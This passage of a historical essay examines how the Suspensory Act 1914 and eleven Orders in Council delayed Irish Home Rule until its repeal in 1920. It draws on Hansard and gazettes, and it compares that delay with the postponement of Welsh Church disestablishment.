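| 3 | 7 September 1916 | 18 March 1917 | 11 | Easter Rising, April; Lloyd George's negotiation fails, July |
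| 4 | 13 March 1917 | 18 September 1917 | 5 | Lloyd George becomes prime minister, December 1916 |
| 5 | 22 August 1917 | 18 March 1918 | 27 | Irish Convention opens, July |
| 6 | 27 February 1918 | 18 September 1918 | 19 | Convention still sitting |
| 7 | 4 September 1918 | 18 March 1919 | 14 | Convention reports; conscription crisis, April |
| 8 | 12 March 1919 | 18 September 1919 | 6 | Armistice, November; Sinn Féin wins the Irish election, December |
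| 9 | 18 August 1919 | 18 March 1920 | 31 | Republican attacks on the police |
| 10 | 2 March 1920 | 18 September 1920 | 16 | Government introduces a bill to replace the 1914 Act |
| 11 | 13 August 1920 | 18 March 1921 | 36 | Replacement bill before Parliament |

The initial twelve months and eleven six-month extensions add up to 78 months, which would have taken the suspension to 18 March 1921. Parliament repealed the Home Rule Act on 23 December 1920, after about 75 months. The last four Orders came after the Armistice of 11 November 1918, when the fighting had stopped but the war had not legally ended. About 25 months of the suspension, roughly a third, came after the Armistice.

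### What it took to make an Order

The king made an Order in Council at a meeting of the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians and officials that by this time formally approved what ministers had already decided. Only a handful of people had to attend. For the next Order made at the palace on 14 September 1915, the Gazette lists four people with the king: the Lord President of the Council, a duke, a viscount and a courtier. The Lord President was Crewe, who a year earlier had told the Lords that nobody should attempt to bring Home Rule into operation until an Amending Bill had passed. The London Gazette (1919) prints the eighth Order between one on the pay of naval wiremen and one on lighthouse staff.

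The *Suspensory Act, 1914* did not require ministers to show Parliament the Orders they made under it. Some other Acts of the period were stricter. The London Gazette (1918) prints the seventh Home Rule Order on the same page as an Order about military service for British subjects in the United States. Ministers could not make the military service Order until the agreement behind it had lain before Parliament for thirty days. Hansard (1917) records ministers presenting the Commons with an Order that postponed another Act of 1914, as the law required. Presenting a document is a weak safeguard, but it at least lets members know that something has happened.

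Parliament kept much tighter control over extensions of its own term than over the suspension of Home Rule. In 1914 Lansdowne had offered to prolong Parliament past the election due in late 1915. From January 1916 Parliament extended its term five times, and each extension needed a new Act that both Houses could debate. Nobody asked members for the same repeated agreement to keep postponing Home Rule.

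Parliament appears not to have debated or voted on any of the eleven Orders. One MP challenged them in October 1916. He thought them illegal on their face and wanted the government to consult the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the Empire's highest court of appeal. The government replied that their legality was not in doubt and that it had no reason to ask (Hansard, 1916). The MP did not explain his objection, but he may have had in mind that the Act allowed ministers to fix "such later date", in the singular, and they had by then fixed three. That would have been a weak argument, since the Interpretation Act 1889 let ministers use a statutory power more than once unless the statute showed a contrary intention.

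Home Rule came up repeatedly. On 7 March 1917, T. P. O'Connor, an Irish Party MP for a Liverpool constituency, moved that Ireland should receive its long-promised free institutions "without further delay" (Hansard, 1917). Lloyd George offered self-government only to the parts of Ireland that clearly wanted it, and Redmond led his party out of the chamber. Century Ireland's *Irish Party stage dramatic walkout of Parliament* reports that Tim Healy, a nationalist outside the party, dismissed the walkout as play-acting. The fourth Order followed on 13 March.

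The six-month term gave ministers ten occasions after the first Order to reconsider the suspension, but they could renew it without explaining their reasons to anyone. A compulsory vote would have made them explain twice a year why the suspension should continue and what they were doing to end it, though it would probably not have stopped the renewals, given the size of the government's majority.

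### The coalition and the Rising

The ministers who wrote the Act in September 1914 supported Home Rule, and they gave themselves the power to extend the suspension. They shared that power with their opponents from May 1915, when Asquith formed a coalition. Bonar Law, Lansdowne and Curzon joined the Cabinet, and Carson became Attorney General. Redmond declined a post. O'Connor told the Commons in 1917 that the coalition had given Nationalists the impression that their political opponents had triumphed.

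With Unionists in office, Home Rule's supporters could no longer assume that they would control the delay. An Act had looked safer than a bill because opponents would have to repeal it, but even without a repeal, Home Rule could stay on the statute book indefinitely without operating, provided that the war continued and somebody renewed the Order. Carson was still Attorney General when ministers made the first Order. The war was going badly, though, and an all-Liberal government would very likely have done the same, so his presence doesn't show that the Order was a Unionist manoeuvre. Having Unionists in government mattered more the following year, when Home Rulers wanted to end the suspension early and needed their Unionist colleagues' consent.

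On Easter Monday, 24 April 1916, more than a thousand rebels seized buildings in Dublin and proclaimed an Irish republic. Most belonged to the minority of the Irish Volunteers who had broken with Redmond over the war. The army defeated them within a week. On the third day of the rising, the government suspended, in Ireland only, the right to trial in a civil court for British subjects charged under the wartime emergency laws (The London Gazette, *A Proclamation for Suspending in Ireland the Operation of Section One*, 1916). Courts martial then tried the leaders, and the army shot fifteen men between 3 and 12 May. The public, which had not sympathised with the rebels at first, began to do so.

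The suspension left the existing British administration in Dublin in place, and in September 1914 ministers assumed it could keep governing. Asquith visited Ireland in May 1916 and, as he reminded the Commons in July, came back struck by "the breakdown of the existing machinery of Irish government" (Hansard (1916)). The Rising also made it hard to sustain Redmond's belief that the nationalists who opposed enlistment were negligible. But his party still held nearly all the nationalist seats, and it had one more chance to show that its methods worked.

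### Lloyd George's negotiation

Asquith asked David Lloyd George, then minister of munitions, to find a settlement. Lloyd George found only one basis on which the Nationalist and Ulster Unionist leaders could agree. Home Rule would start as soon as Parliament had approved the necessary changes, and six northern counties would stay outside it: Antrim, Armagh, Down, Fermanagh, Londonderry and Tyrone.

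Asquith described the terms on 10 July. Ireland's existing Westminster MPs would form the lower house in Dublin, so no election would be needed. London would appoint the judges of the Irish appeal court and keep full control of everything connected with the war. The arrangement would last until twelve months after the war, and if Parliament had not made permanent provision by then, an Order in Council would extend it until Parliament did. The terms reused the Suspensory Act's mechanism, but another failure to agree would now keep a Dublin parliament sitting instead of preventing it from meeting.

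By mid-1916, the optimists of 1914 had a better case than hindsight suggests. The parties had failed to agree at Buckingham Palace in 1914 on an area to exclude. Two years later, Carson and Redmond each persuaded their own side in Ulster to accept the same six counties, though many on both sides disliked it. Asquith credited the war. In the second week of the battle of the Somme, he said that the sacrifices of the Ulster Division and of Irish regiments from every province were creating a new bond between them.

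But the two leaders had not agreed on how long the exclusion would last. Redmond understood it as temporary, like the rest of the scheme. Lloyd George had assured Carson in writing that Ulster would not have to join the rest of Ireland against its will when the provisional period ended. Asquith told the Commons that the bill was in a sense provisional, then said in answer to a question that the six counties could not be included without another bill. Unionist ministers, including Lansdowne, wanted this put beyond doubt. The Cabinet also decided to reduce the number of Irish members at Westminster after the next election, although the agreement had promised to keep them all.

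According to Hansard (1916), Redmond complained on 24 July that two ministers had sent for him to announce these decisions and had told him they had no authority to discuss them. He said he stood by every word of the original agreement. Asquith answered that the government would not introduce any bill without the prospect of "substantial agreement" between the main parties, and the scheme collapsed.

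Ministers had assumed in 1914 that time and shared fighting would make an Amending Bill easier to agree. They were partly right, since the parties settled the area to be excluded and the starting date. But the parties could not agree on Ulster's position once the temporary arrangement ended, which had also divided them over the six-year exclusion proposed in 1914. The war had not softened that disagreement, and the coalition had brought determined Unionists into government, where they could insist on their answer.

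The third Order came six weeks later. *Home Rule Act* (1916), a cable item in Wellington's Dominion newspaper, reported it in one sentence. The next item reported that Sinn Féin support had grown since the rebellion and that a new Irish Nation League, which opposed the exclusion of Ulster, was about to hold its first mass meeting in Dublin.

### The Amending Bill that never came

The government never introduced the Amending Bill that Asquith had promised in September 1914. An earlier Amending Bill, sent from the Lords, had its first reading in the Commons on 15 July 1914, as Hansard's *Government of Ireland (Amendment) Bill [Lords]* (1914) shows. The peers had altered it so heavily that Asquith, by his own account in Hansard, could have asked the Commons to accept at most two or three clauses. It never had a second reading there, and it lapsed when the session closed on 18 September.

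Asquith had pledged a new bill for the next session, which opened in November 1914. In March 1915 an MP asked whether the government meant to proceed with it during the present Parliament. McKenna, still home secretary, replied that he could not make any statement at present (Hansard (1915)). The session ended in January 1916 without a bill, which broke that part of the pledge.

The settlement of 1916 came closest to fulfilling the promise of an amending bill. The government had a draft, which Redmond had seen, and in Hansard's *Amending Bill* Asquith says he intends to introduce it the following week. He abandoned it five days later. John Dillon, Redmond's deputy, then moved that the government at once disclose its plans for governing Ireland during the war, since it no longer meant to introduce what he called its "long promised Bill" (Hansard (1916)).

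In 1914 Asquith had promised the bill without making its introduction depend on agreement. From July 1916 he would introduce only an agreed bill, so any of the main parties could block it by withholding consent. There was a decent argument for this condition, because a bill imposed on Ulster or on the Nationalists might have caused more trouble than it cured. But Asquith had also promised in 1914 that the bill would come before Home Rule could start. That deadline put no pressure on anyone as long as ministers could delay Home Rule, since each new Order also postponed the date by which they needed the bill.

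Lloyd George, who became prime minister in December 1916, nearly legislated twice more. In May 1917 he offered immediate Home Rule excluding the six counties, and Redmond refused. In April 1918 he promised a Home Rule bill to accompany conscription, and a Cabinet committee drafted one, but the government dropped it that summer. The Irish bill it finally introduced in 1920 repealed the 1914 Act rather than amending it.

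### The Convention, conscription and the 1918 election

Redmond refused the offer of May 1917 but accepted the alternative, a convention of Irishmen who would try to write their own constitution. Lloyd George promised to legislate if they reached substantial agreement. The Irish Convention met in Dublin from July 1917 to April 1918. Its members, about ninety in all, came mainly from the old parties, local councils, the churches and business. Sinn Féin, which had begun to win by-elections, refused to attend.

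William O'Brien also stayed away from the Convention, although he had asked in 1914 for something that sounds very similar. In Library Ireland's *Mr. Lloyd George's "Irish Convention" (1917)*, he treats it as a way to keep Irishmen talking for eight months while Britain secured American help. His account is hostile, and the United States had already declared war three months before the Convention met. Even so, he conceded that Lloyd George would have welcomed a settlement.

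Some members of the Convention moved a long way. Midleton, who in 1914 had asked why fighting side by side should change anybody's mind, led the southern Unionists in offering to accept a parliament for all Ireland if London kept control of customs duties. Redmond was willing to accept, but several Catholic bishops and his colleague Joseph Devlin, who led the Ulster Nationalists, were not. The Ulster Unionists rejected any parliament in Dublin. Redmond died in March 1918, and a month later the Convention adopted its report by 44 votes to 29, with Ulster Unionists and dissenting Nationalists voting against it.

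In September 1914, politicians at Westminster assumed that an agreement between the established Irish leaders would settle Ireland's future. By 1918 those leaders still could not agree, and it was doubtful that an agreement between them would be enough. Even a unanimous report from the Irish Convention would have had to win over supporters of Sinn Féin, which had taken no part in the Convention.

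The government received the report during a military emergency. Germany had broken through the British lines in France in March, and on 9 April Lloyd George asked Parliament to extend conscription to Ireland. The Spectator (1918) blamed ministers' "apathy and neglect" for the growth of Sinn Féin, and reported that Devlin had moved to adjourn the debate in protest. A week later the Commons received a petition against the measure from 500 inhabitants of Ballindaggen, County Wexford (Hansard, 1918). After the bill passed, the Irish Party left Westminster and joined Sinn Féin, the Catholic bishops and the trade unions in a campaign of resistance. The government never enforced conscription in Ireland.

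Asquith had argued in 1914 that putting Home Rule on the statute book would bring increasing Irish loyalty to the war effort. The crisis ended that hope, and Redmond's hope that common service would bring reconciliation, because military service itself had become the grievance. It also damaged the Irish Party in practice, because its members walked out of Parliament, as Sinn Féin had long urged them to do, and voters could reasonably wonder why they had not done so sooner.

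Ireland voted on 14 December 1918 in its first general election for eight years. A new franchise law had roughly tripled the electorate. Sinn Féin won 73 of the 105 Irish seats and Unionists won 26. The Irish Party, which had held about 70, won six, and O'Connor kept his seat in Liverpool. The seat totals exaggerate the change somewhat, since Sinn Féin received a little under half the votes cast. However, 25 of its candidates were unopposed, so no votes were cast in their contests. Sinn Féin's members refused to go to Westminster. On 21 January 1919, those who were not in prison or abroad met in Dublin as Dáil Éireann, the parliament of an independent republic.

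The Suspensory Act had postponed a Dublin parliament on the assumption that the nationalists who won Irish elections would still want to sit in it, under the Crown and within the powers Westminster allowed. Voters had now replaced nearly all of them with people who had promised not to sit in such a parliament. Seven weeks after the Dáil first met, ministers made the eighth Order. It used the same words as the one The Edinburgh Gazette (1917) had printed eighteen months before, except for the running total of extensions and the list of earlier Orders.

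## What ended the suspension?

The suspension ended when Parliament repealed the Home Rule Act in December 1920. The war had still not legally ended, so the suspension never reached the outer limit set in 1914. Ministers had warned for more than a year that this limit was close, although they had the power to decide when it would arrive.

### The legal end of the war

The UK Parliament's *Termination of the Present War (Definition) Act, 1918* supplied the missing definition of the end of the war on 21 November, ten days after the Armistice. It let ministers declare, by Order in Council, the date on which the war would count as over for every Act that referred to it. They had to choose a date "as nearly as may be" to the ratification of the peace treaty or treaties, but their choice was conclusive, which left little room for a challenge in court.

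Three days earlier, the Commons had approved a stricter rule, under which the date could not be later than ratification (Hansard, 1918). Christopher Addison, the minister in charge, had even removed a phrase that would have let the treaties set a later date, because an MP was uneasy about it. But the bill became law without this limit, so the ministers who could extend the suspension of Home Rule also decided when their power to extend it would end.

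In July 1919, just after Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, the Attorney General, Sir Gordon Hewart, told an MP that ministers could go by the German treaty alone or wait for the others in deciding when the war had ended. It was "a matter of discretion" (Hansard, 1919). Bonar Law, now Leader of the House in Lloyd George's coalition, settled on the later date. He said on 18 August that the government would not declare a general end to the war until peace with every enemy had been ratified (Hansard, 1919). Ministers made the ninth Order extending the suspension the same day.

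An Order made on 10 August 1921 (The Edinburgh Gazette, 1921) finally set the end of the war at midnight on 31 August. It cited the ratified treaties with Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria but left out the Ottoman Empire, which had signed a treaty a year earlier and never ratified it. A new treaty did not take effect until 1924.

| Possible end of the war | Date | Home Rule by then |
|---|---|---|
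| Armistice | 11 November 1918 | Suspended; Redmond's old party still held most nationalist seats |
| German treaty takes effect | 10 January 1920 | Suspended; ministers had announced a replacement |
| Date that ministers declared | 31 August 1921 | Repealed eight months earlier |
| Turkish treaty takes effect | 6 August 1924 | Repealed; most of Ireland had left the United Kingdom |

### What ministers said in 1919

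For most of 1919 ministers did not explain what would happen to Home Rule when peace came. Murphy (1986), in *Walter Long and the making of the Government of Ireland Act, 1919–20*, describes Home Rule as "dead as a practical issue" from the autumn of 1918 until late 1919, while the government concentrated on suppressing republican violence. In April 1919 an MP asked Bonar Law whether the Act would take effect as soon as peace was declared, and he replied that it would be a mistake to think so (Hansard, 1919). He may have meant only that new legislation would come first, though he did not say so.

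A cable of 8 October, printed in Dominion's *The Irish Bill* (1919), reported advice from the government's law officers that Home Rule would operate automatically once Turkey, the last enemy, signed a peace treaty, "probably six weeks hence". Century Ireland's *Partition looms as committee established to find Irish solution* describes a report in the Irish Independent, a Dublin newspaper, that the trigger would be ratification rather than signature. The Independent attributed the government's new urgency partly to this advice and partly to the damage that American support for Irish self-determination was doing to Britain's relations with the United States.

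On 6 November, Bonar Law still called the Act's position a legal question for a colleague (Hansard, 1919). But twelve days later he said that, unless Parliament legislated first, Home Rule would come into operation when the last of the peace treaties was ratified (Hansard, 1919).

The law had not changed since April. "Automatically" was a slight exaggeration, since the Home Rule Act's own timetable would still have had to run, but ministers could no longer have legally suspended the Act.

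On 22 December 1919, three days after gunmen tried to kill the Viceroy in Dublin, Lloyd George confirmed to the Commons that the Government of Ireland Act 1914 would start automatically when the war ceased unless Parliament postponed, repealed or altered it (Hansard, 1919). He said, "There is no section in Ireland that wants the Act of 1914." But he thought this was not reason enough to abandon it, because he knew of no proposal acceptable to Britain that had any chance of acceptance in Ireland.

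He relied instead on two practical objections. The first was that the 1914 Act would have given the Irish government a fixed sum to cover its services, with a surplus that started at £500,000 a year and shrank to £200,000. Costs had since doubled, and he compared the surplus to a sand castle that the first wave would wash away. The second was Asquith's pledge to Ulster. Lloyd George restated it in the stronger form that Crewe had used, which was that Home Rule could not start until Parliament had passed an Act dealing with Ulster.

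The law therefore required Home Rule to take effect when peace came, but the pledge ruled that out without another Act. Crewe had expected this conflict to force an amendment. For five years it had not, because ministers could always delay Home Rule with another Order, but they now expected to lose that power.

### Long's committee

In October 1919 Lloyd George appointed a Cabinet committee to draft a new Home Rule bill. Its chairman was Walter Long, a minister who had once led the Irish Unionists in Parliament. The historian Cormac Moore (2020), in *The Government of Ireland Act 1920*, says its purpose was to stop the 1914 Act from taking effect by default. The committee had no nationalist members, and the only Irishmen it consulted were James Craig, a leading Ulster Unionist, and his associates.

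At its first meeting the committee chose two parliaments, one for Ulster and one for the rest of Ireland, with a joint council between them. It sent the Cabinet four reports between 4 November and 2 December. This was quick, but the committee had an earlier draft to build on. As Murphy notes, Long had chaired another committee in 1918, whose unused bill would have excluded six counties, subject to a vote at the end of the war and another seven years later. That bill also included a council for all Ireland.

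Long's committee wanted the northern parliament to cover all nine counties of Ulster. Protestants and Catholics would then have been fairly evenly balanced, and the committee hoped this would make the division less purely religious and eventual union easier. Ulster Unionist leaders wanted six counties because they doubted they could keep control of nine. The government gave way to them in early 1920.

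Bonar Law told the Commons on 30 March 1920 that "it is not free choice which has made us introduce this Bill" at that time (Hansard, 1920). The 1914 Act was on the statute book, and the last peace treaty would soon bring it into operation. He ruled out simple repeal, partly because his party had promised at the 1918 election to deal with Irish self-government. He called another suspension "hardly possible". Ministers were still extending the existing suspension by Order, but once the war legally ended they would have needed a new Act to continue it.

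The next day, Carson said he still opposed Home Rule and would not vote for the bill. But if he helped to defeat it, he said, "I bring into force automatically the Act of 1914", and Ulster would have to take up arms again for six counties that the bill already offered. He promised to do nothing to stop it (Hansard, 1920). The Commons gave the bill its second reading by 348 votes to 94 (Papers Past).

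### What the 1920 Act did

The Government of Ireland Act 1920 became law on 23 December. Section 76(2) repealed the Home Rule Act of 1914, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Government of Ireland Act* notes. The new Act created a parliament in Belfast for six counties and another in Dublin for the remaining twenty-six. Both could legislate on domestic matters such as education, agriculture and local government. Westminster kept defence, foreign affairs and the main taxes, including customs and income tax, and 46 Irish members would still sit there.

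A Council of Ireland, with twenty members from each parliament and a president chosen by the Crown, would handle railways and a few other shared matters. The two parliaments could give it more powers by passing identical Acts, or replace it with a single Irish parliament without London's approval. Asquith objected that this gave the northern parliament a permanent veto over Irish unity.

Unlike the 1914 Act, the Act also provided for a refusal to take part. Lord Birkenhead, the Lord Chancellor, told the Lords in November 1920 that ministers could dissolve either parliament if voters returned fewer than half its members, or if fewer than half took the oath within fourteen days of its first meeting. Ministers would then govern that part of Ireland through appointed officials, which he called "Crown Colony Government" (Hansard, 1920). He admitted that this would happen in the south unless voters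 there had changed their minds, since seventy Irish members were pledged to a republic and nothing else.

By now some nationalists and unionists wanted the government to scrap the 1920 Act or delay it until it was less likely to cause violence. Lloyd George refused in March 1921, according to Creative Centenaries' *Lloyd George Refuses to Delay Elections to Northern and Southern Parliaments*. The Act took effect on 3 May, and both parts of Ireland held elections that month.

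In the north, Unionists won 40 of the 52 seats and the nationalist members stayed away from the parliament. In the south, all 128 candidates won unopposed. Sinn Féin took 124 of the seats and treated the result as the election of a new Dáil. Only the four members for Dublin University attended the southern House of Commons in June, and it adjourned in July, two days after a truce between British and republican forces.

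The northern parliament began with very limited powers. Moore explains that the British government at first refused to transfer services such as policing until the south had a working government too. It dropped this condition in November 1921, during negotiations with Sinn Féin. The Anglo-Irish Treaty of 6 December then made Ireland a self-governing dominion, the Irish Free State, and allowed the north to opt out, which it did. The Council of Ireland never met, and the parliament in Belfast lasted until 1972.

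The lasting part of the 1920 Act was a Home Rule parliament for the part of Ireland that had resisted Home Rule. According to Hansard's *Government of Ireland Bill*, Captain Charles Craig, an Ulster Unionist MP and James Craig's brother, had called the bill "the amending Bill" and said it achieved the aims for which his side had armed in 1914. He had some reason to call it that, because the bill gave Ulster the exclusion from Dublin rule that Unionists had sought from the Amending Bill of 1914.

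### Was the automatic start a safeguard?

The automatic start was arguably the only effective safeguard in the Suspensory Act. Years of renewable delay had produced drafts, negotiations and a convention, but no legislation. Within about fourteen months of the reported legal advice, Parliament had passed a new Act. Carson's conduct is particularly strong evidence of the automatic start's effect. In 1914 he had been ready to resist Home Rule by force, but in 1920 he let a Home Rule bill pass because he feared that the 1914 Act would otherwise take effect. That November he wrote to Birkenhead that Ulster would still have preferred the Union but could not keep it with the 1914 Act on the statute book.

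Bonar Law and Carson both had reason to say that they had no choice, because they were explaining a retreat to followers who had fought Home Rule for decades. The government also had other reasons to act, including American opinion, its election promise and the violence in Ireland. The deadline was less fixed than ministers suggested. In October 1919 the newspapers put it six weeks away, but the war did not legally end for almost two years. Parliament could also have passed another suspension, and Century Ireland reports that a further year's delay was among the options being discussed that October.

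Still, ministers could not know how slowly the treaties would come, and another suspension would have needed an open vote in Parliament, unlike the earlier Orders. The deadline probably had a large influence on when they legislated. It had much less influence on the bill's contents, since any new law that dealt with the 1914 Act would have removed the threat. Captain Wedgwood Benn, a Liberal MP, complained in the summer of 1920 that the repeal clause was the only one that mattered and that the government had brought in the whole bill to escape its pledge to Ireland. According to Hansard's *Clause 70 short title and repeal*, the Commons had just refused, by 179 votes to 17, to postpone that clause until it had settled the financial ones.

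The threat was also partly empty, because if ministers had let the deadline pass, they would have had a legal duty to start Home Rule but no practical way to do it. In the same debate, Carson told the Commons that the old Act had to come into force at the peace but that "it has got no legs". He pointed out that Parliament had changed the franchise since 1914, so the Act no longer contained a usable system for electing a Dublin parliament.

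Critics also complain that the deadline produced hurried law when the situation was already lost. History Ireland's *100 Years Ago* describes Long's committee as starting work nearly a year behind events. Asquith told the Commons that he regretted the government had not acted two years earlier, when the old nationalist party was still beating Sinn Féin in by-elections. Bonar Law asked why Asquith did not say three or four years, when he himself would have been responsible.

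The charge of haste fits the bill's drafting better than its passage through Parliament, which took about ten months. More time would not have helped much in the south, where the elected majority wanted a republic and no party in the Commons was prepared to grant one. But according to The Spectator (1920), Crewe and Dunraven, who had both argued over the suspension in 1914, accepted in December 1920 that the north would make the scheme work.

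If Parliament had defined the end of the war as the Armistice, ministers would have faced the decision a year sooner. But Ireland was to vote less than five weeks after the Armistice, and Sinn Féin was already winning. Waiting for the treaties gave ministers more time, but the timing of the treaties did not depend on whether Ireland was any closer to a settlement.

Aneurin Williams, another Liberal MP, suggested keeping the 1914 Act suspended until it was clear whether its replacement worked, so that Ireland would still have the old Act if the new one failed. The new Act did fail in the south within a year, but by then Sinn Féin's negotiators had obtained far more from the Treaty than the 1914 Act had offered.

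## Did the suspension itself defeat Home Rule?

Parliament suspended two laws on 18 September 1914. Home Rule never took effect, but the law disestablishing the Church of England in Wales did, on 31 March 1920, after a delay of five and a half years. A long suspension was therefore not enough by itself to defeat a law.

The same government forced the Government of Ireland Act and the Welsh Church Act past the Lords under the Parliament Act, the same Unionists opposed them, and the same clause and the same war delayed them.

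### How the Welsh Church spent the delay

Besides disestablishing the Church, the Welsh Act provided for disendowment, which meant transferring much of its inherited income, mostly to the Welsh county councils.

The Welsh Act already allowed between six and twelve months before disestablishment. The Suspensory Act made twelve months the minimum instead of the maximum. The Archbishop of Canterbury called this a "mockery of alleviation", according to Hansard, because the Church would almost certainly have had the twelve months anyway. It would also have to reorganise during the war and replace the money it was losing. He put the loss at £100,000 a year, and another peer put it at £157,000. The Bishop of St Asaph, A. G. Edwards, agreed that the government was conceding nothing.

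On 17 September, the Lords gave up their attempt to halt the Welsh preparations. Lord St Aldwyn, who had led the attempt, told the peers then that he was confident the Welsh Act would be repealed if the government lost the next election (Hansard, 1914).

In January 1915 the Duke of Devonshire introduced a bill to suspend the Welsh Act for the same period as the Irish Act, according to Hansard (1915). Ministers persuaded the Unionist peers to accept instead a government bill that would have put off disestablishment until at least six months after the war. In return, the Unionist leaders agreed not to propose repeal or amendment before that date unless both parties consented.

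Nobody had consulted the Welsh Liberal MPs, who learned the terms from a debate in the Lords. They objected on 15 March (Hansard, 1915). Ellis Griffith, the member for Anglesey, thought the Unionist promise worthless because the Unionists could not repeal the Act in opposition anyway, and in office they would only have to wait until the seventh month. His colleague Walter Roch feared an election between the end of the war and the start of the Act, when opponents could ask voters for one more effort to stop a law that was not yet working. Once it was working, he argued, its supporters could tell people to make the best of it.

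The new coalition withdrew the bill in July to avoid a public quarrel. Welsh Liberals and Church leaders accepted an Order in Council that would postpone disestablishment until the end of the war, according to Hansard's *Welsh Church (Postponement) Bill* (1915). Lord Robert Cecil, speaking for the Church's side, pointed out that the promise not to seek repeal had disappeared along with the bill. The next day St Aldwyn warned the Lords that ministers had no power to postpone the date beyond the end of the war, and that Parliament might not be sitting when peace came. Crewe promised only to think about it (Hansard, 1915).

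Hansard's *Welsh Disestablishment* (1915) shows that Crewe read the Order to the Lords on 14 September, the day ministers made it, because the Bishop of St Asaph had asked about the current position.

Churchmen had said they could not reorganise in wartime, but the length of the war gave them time to do so. *Disestablishment*, a centenary lecture by Watkin, describes how the four Welsh dioceses set up a joint Convention. It decided that they should form a separate province of the Anglican Communion with its own archbishop, and it asked three senior judges to write a constitution.

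The Welsh Act also allowed for the Church not being ready. On the date of disestablishment, church law would cease to be part of the law of Wales but would still bind the Church's members as though they had agreed to it among themselves. McKenna told the Commons in 1914 that even the new body of trustees was optional. According to Hansard, he said that if the Church failed to create one, its property would be held by a body that did not represent it.

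### The missing million

The delay still upset the Welsh Act's finances. The Church's main endowment was tithe, by then an annual charge on land that followed the seven-year average price of grain. In 1914 it stood at about £77 for every £100 of its nominal value. Edward Shortt, the home secretary in 1919, expected wartime prices to push it to £136 by 1920.

Under the Welsh Church Act 1914, the Church could ask for a lump sum in place of the income its existing clergy would have drawn for life. The Welsh Church Commissioners, who were to take over the Church's property, would have to calculate this sum with tithe at £136, but a 1918 law had capped the tithe anyone could collect at £109 for seven years. The commissioners would owe the Church £3.4 million and could borrow only about £2.4 million, even with extra help on local taxes. Shortt told the Commons in August 1919 that Parliament must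 either find the missing million or drop the 1914 Act, according to Hansard's *Welsh Church Temporalities Bill*.

Haydn Jones, a Welsh Liberal who opposed the grant, recalled the promise of 1914 that nobody would suffer by the suspension. He said the clergy's interests had been worth about £2.15 million in 1915, and he blamed the delay for the whole increase since then. The war had raised prices and interest rates, but the commissioners would have paid the old price if the Act had taken effect on time.

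A more serious flaw was that the commissioners' term ran out on 31 December 1919. The Act transferred the Church's property to them only on the date of disestablishment, which the Order had fixed at the end of the war. Robert Cecil and William Ormsby-Gore, who both opposed the Act, pointed out that if the last peace treaty came after December, there would be no commissioners to receive the property and disendowment would fail. They were right to doubt the timing, since even the German treaty did not take effect until 10 January 1920.

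So without further legislation, the Welsh Act would have partly failed too. An Act of 1919 supplied the million pounds and extended the commissioners' term. It also fixed disestablishment for 31 March 1920, regardless of the Suspensory Act or any Order made under it. Hansard (1919) records an attempt to bring the date forward to 31 December, which its mover said would save the Treasury at least £282,000. The minister replied that the church bodies could not finish their work by then. The Church therefore had more than sixteen months after the Armistice to prepare, although in 1915 it had asked for only six.

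### Why Parliament rescued one law and replaced the other

By 1919 both the Welsh Church Act and the Home Rule Act needed a further Act of Parliament. The remaining Welsh issue was mostly money, which the Treasury could provide, and nobody had been waiting for an Amending Bill as they had in the Irish case. The Irish dispute was over whether Ulster should come under a Dublin parliament, which no grant could have settled.

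The people who had argued over the Welsh bill in 1914 were also still there to settle it in 1919. The Bishop of St Asaph, who had protested against the Suspensory Bill in September 1914, wrote to Bonar Law in 1919 that he was prepared to accept the new bill as it stood. He became the first Archbishop of Wales in 1920. Lloyd George, the best-known Welsh supporter of disestablishment, was now prime minister. On the Home Rule side, by contrast, Redmond had died and his party held only seven seats.

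Bonar Law needed the bishop's letter because he had said in April 1914 that one of the first things a Unionist government would do was give the Welsh Church its money back. Lord Hugh Cecil, Robert's brother, read this statement to the Commons in 1919 and accused him of betraying the Church. Bonar Law replied that he belonged to a coalition, not a Unionist government, and that those entitled to speak for the Church had accepted the bill. Their committee still objected to disendowment in principle and regretted losing the ancient churchyards, but wanted an immediate settlement. The bill passed its second reading by 182 votes to 37, with Haydn Jones and Robert Cecil voting against it for opposite reasons.

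In Ireland nobody could have given consent of that kind on behalf of the nationalist majority except Sinn Féin, which would have refused.

Preparing for disestablishment seems to have changed some churchmen's minds about it. Sir Arthur Boscawen, who had fought it since his first speech in Parliament, told the Commons in 1919 that he still disliked it, but he described a growing feeling in Wales that a separate province would free the Church from the charge of being alien. Churchmen had begun to plan for something they could value, although their friends in the Lords had tried hard to stop the preparations. In Ireland, nationalists had no equivalent work to do because the Suspensory Act forbade any steps to put Home Rule into operation. Such work might have kept their interest alive, but preparations for a Dublin parliament would also have alarmed Ulster.

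The Church had no private army, and it could not have stopped disestablishment by refusing to co-operate, because the state was mainly withdrawing its own support and taking property the law already allowed it to take. But Home Rule needed people to elect a parliament, sit in it and obey its laws. Ulster Unionists had refused to do this in 1914, and by 1919 most nationalist voters had chosen members who also refused.

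Redmond had hoped that shared service in the war would reconcile the two sides in Ireland. Something like this may have happened in Wales. Thomas Griffiths, a Labour MP and trade union leader, told the Commons that he had seen Church and Nonconformist boys work alongside each other for years without speaking, and that making munitions and fighting in the trenches together had ended this. He was urging members to pass the bill, so he had reason to exaggerate. But Watkin also writes that feelings had softened by 1920, mainly because every denomination had lost so many men. It was probably easier to give up a quarrel about church property than one about which parliament should govern Ulster.

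### Delay or Ulster?

Historians and other writers disagree about how much the delay mattered. A common view, shared by the Law Society of Ireland, is that most of the population would have warmly welcomed Home Rule in 1914 but that Redmond's party had become redundant by 1918. Dublin Review of Books' *The Thing That Never Was* (2012), an essay for the bill's centenary, calls Redmond "almost unbelievably unlucky". It lists as his misfortunes Ulster's resistance, a long war, a rebellion and the decision to impose conscription on Ireland, though he died a month before that decision. All of these except Ulster's resistance struck his party while it was waiting for a parliament. The party would at least have had something to show voters if that parliament had already been sitting.

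The same essay quotes Stephen Gwynn, one of Redmond's colleagues, who wrote that the day in July 1916 when the deal over the six counties collapsed "really finished the constitutional party". If he was right, a broken agreement did more harm than the passing of time, although the suspension was the reason Redmond still had to negotiate. According to a review in the Dublin Review of Books, the historian John Dorney stresses that from about 1912, before the suspension, the party was much weaker than it looked.

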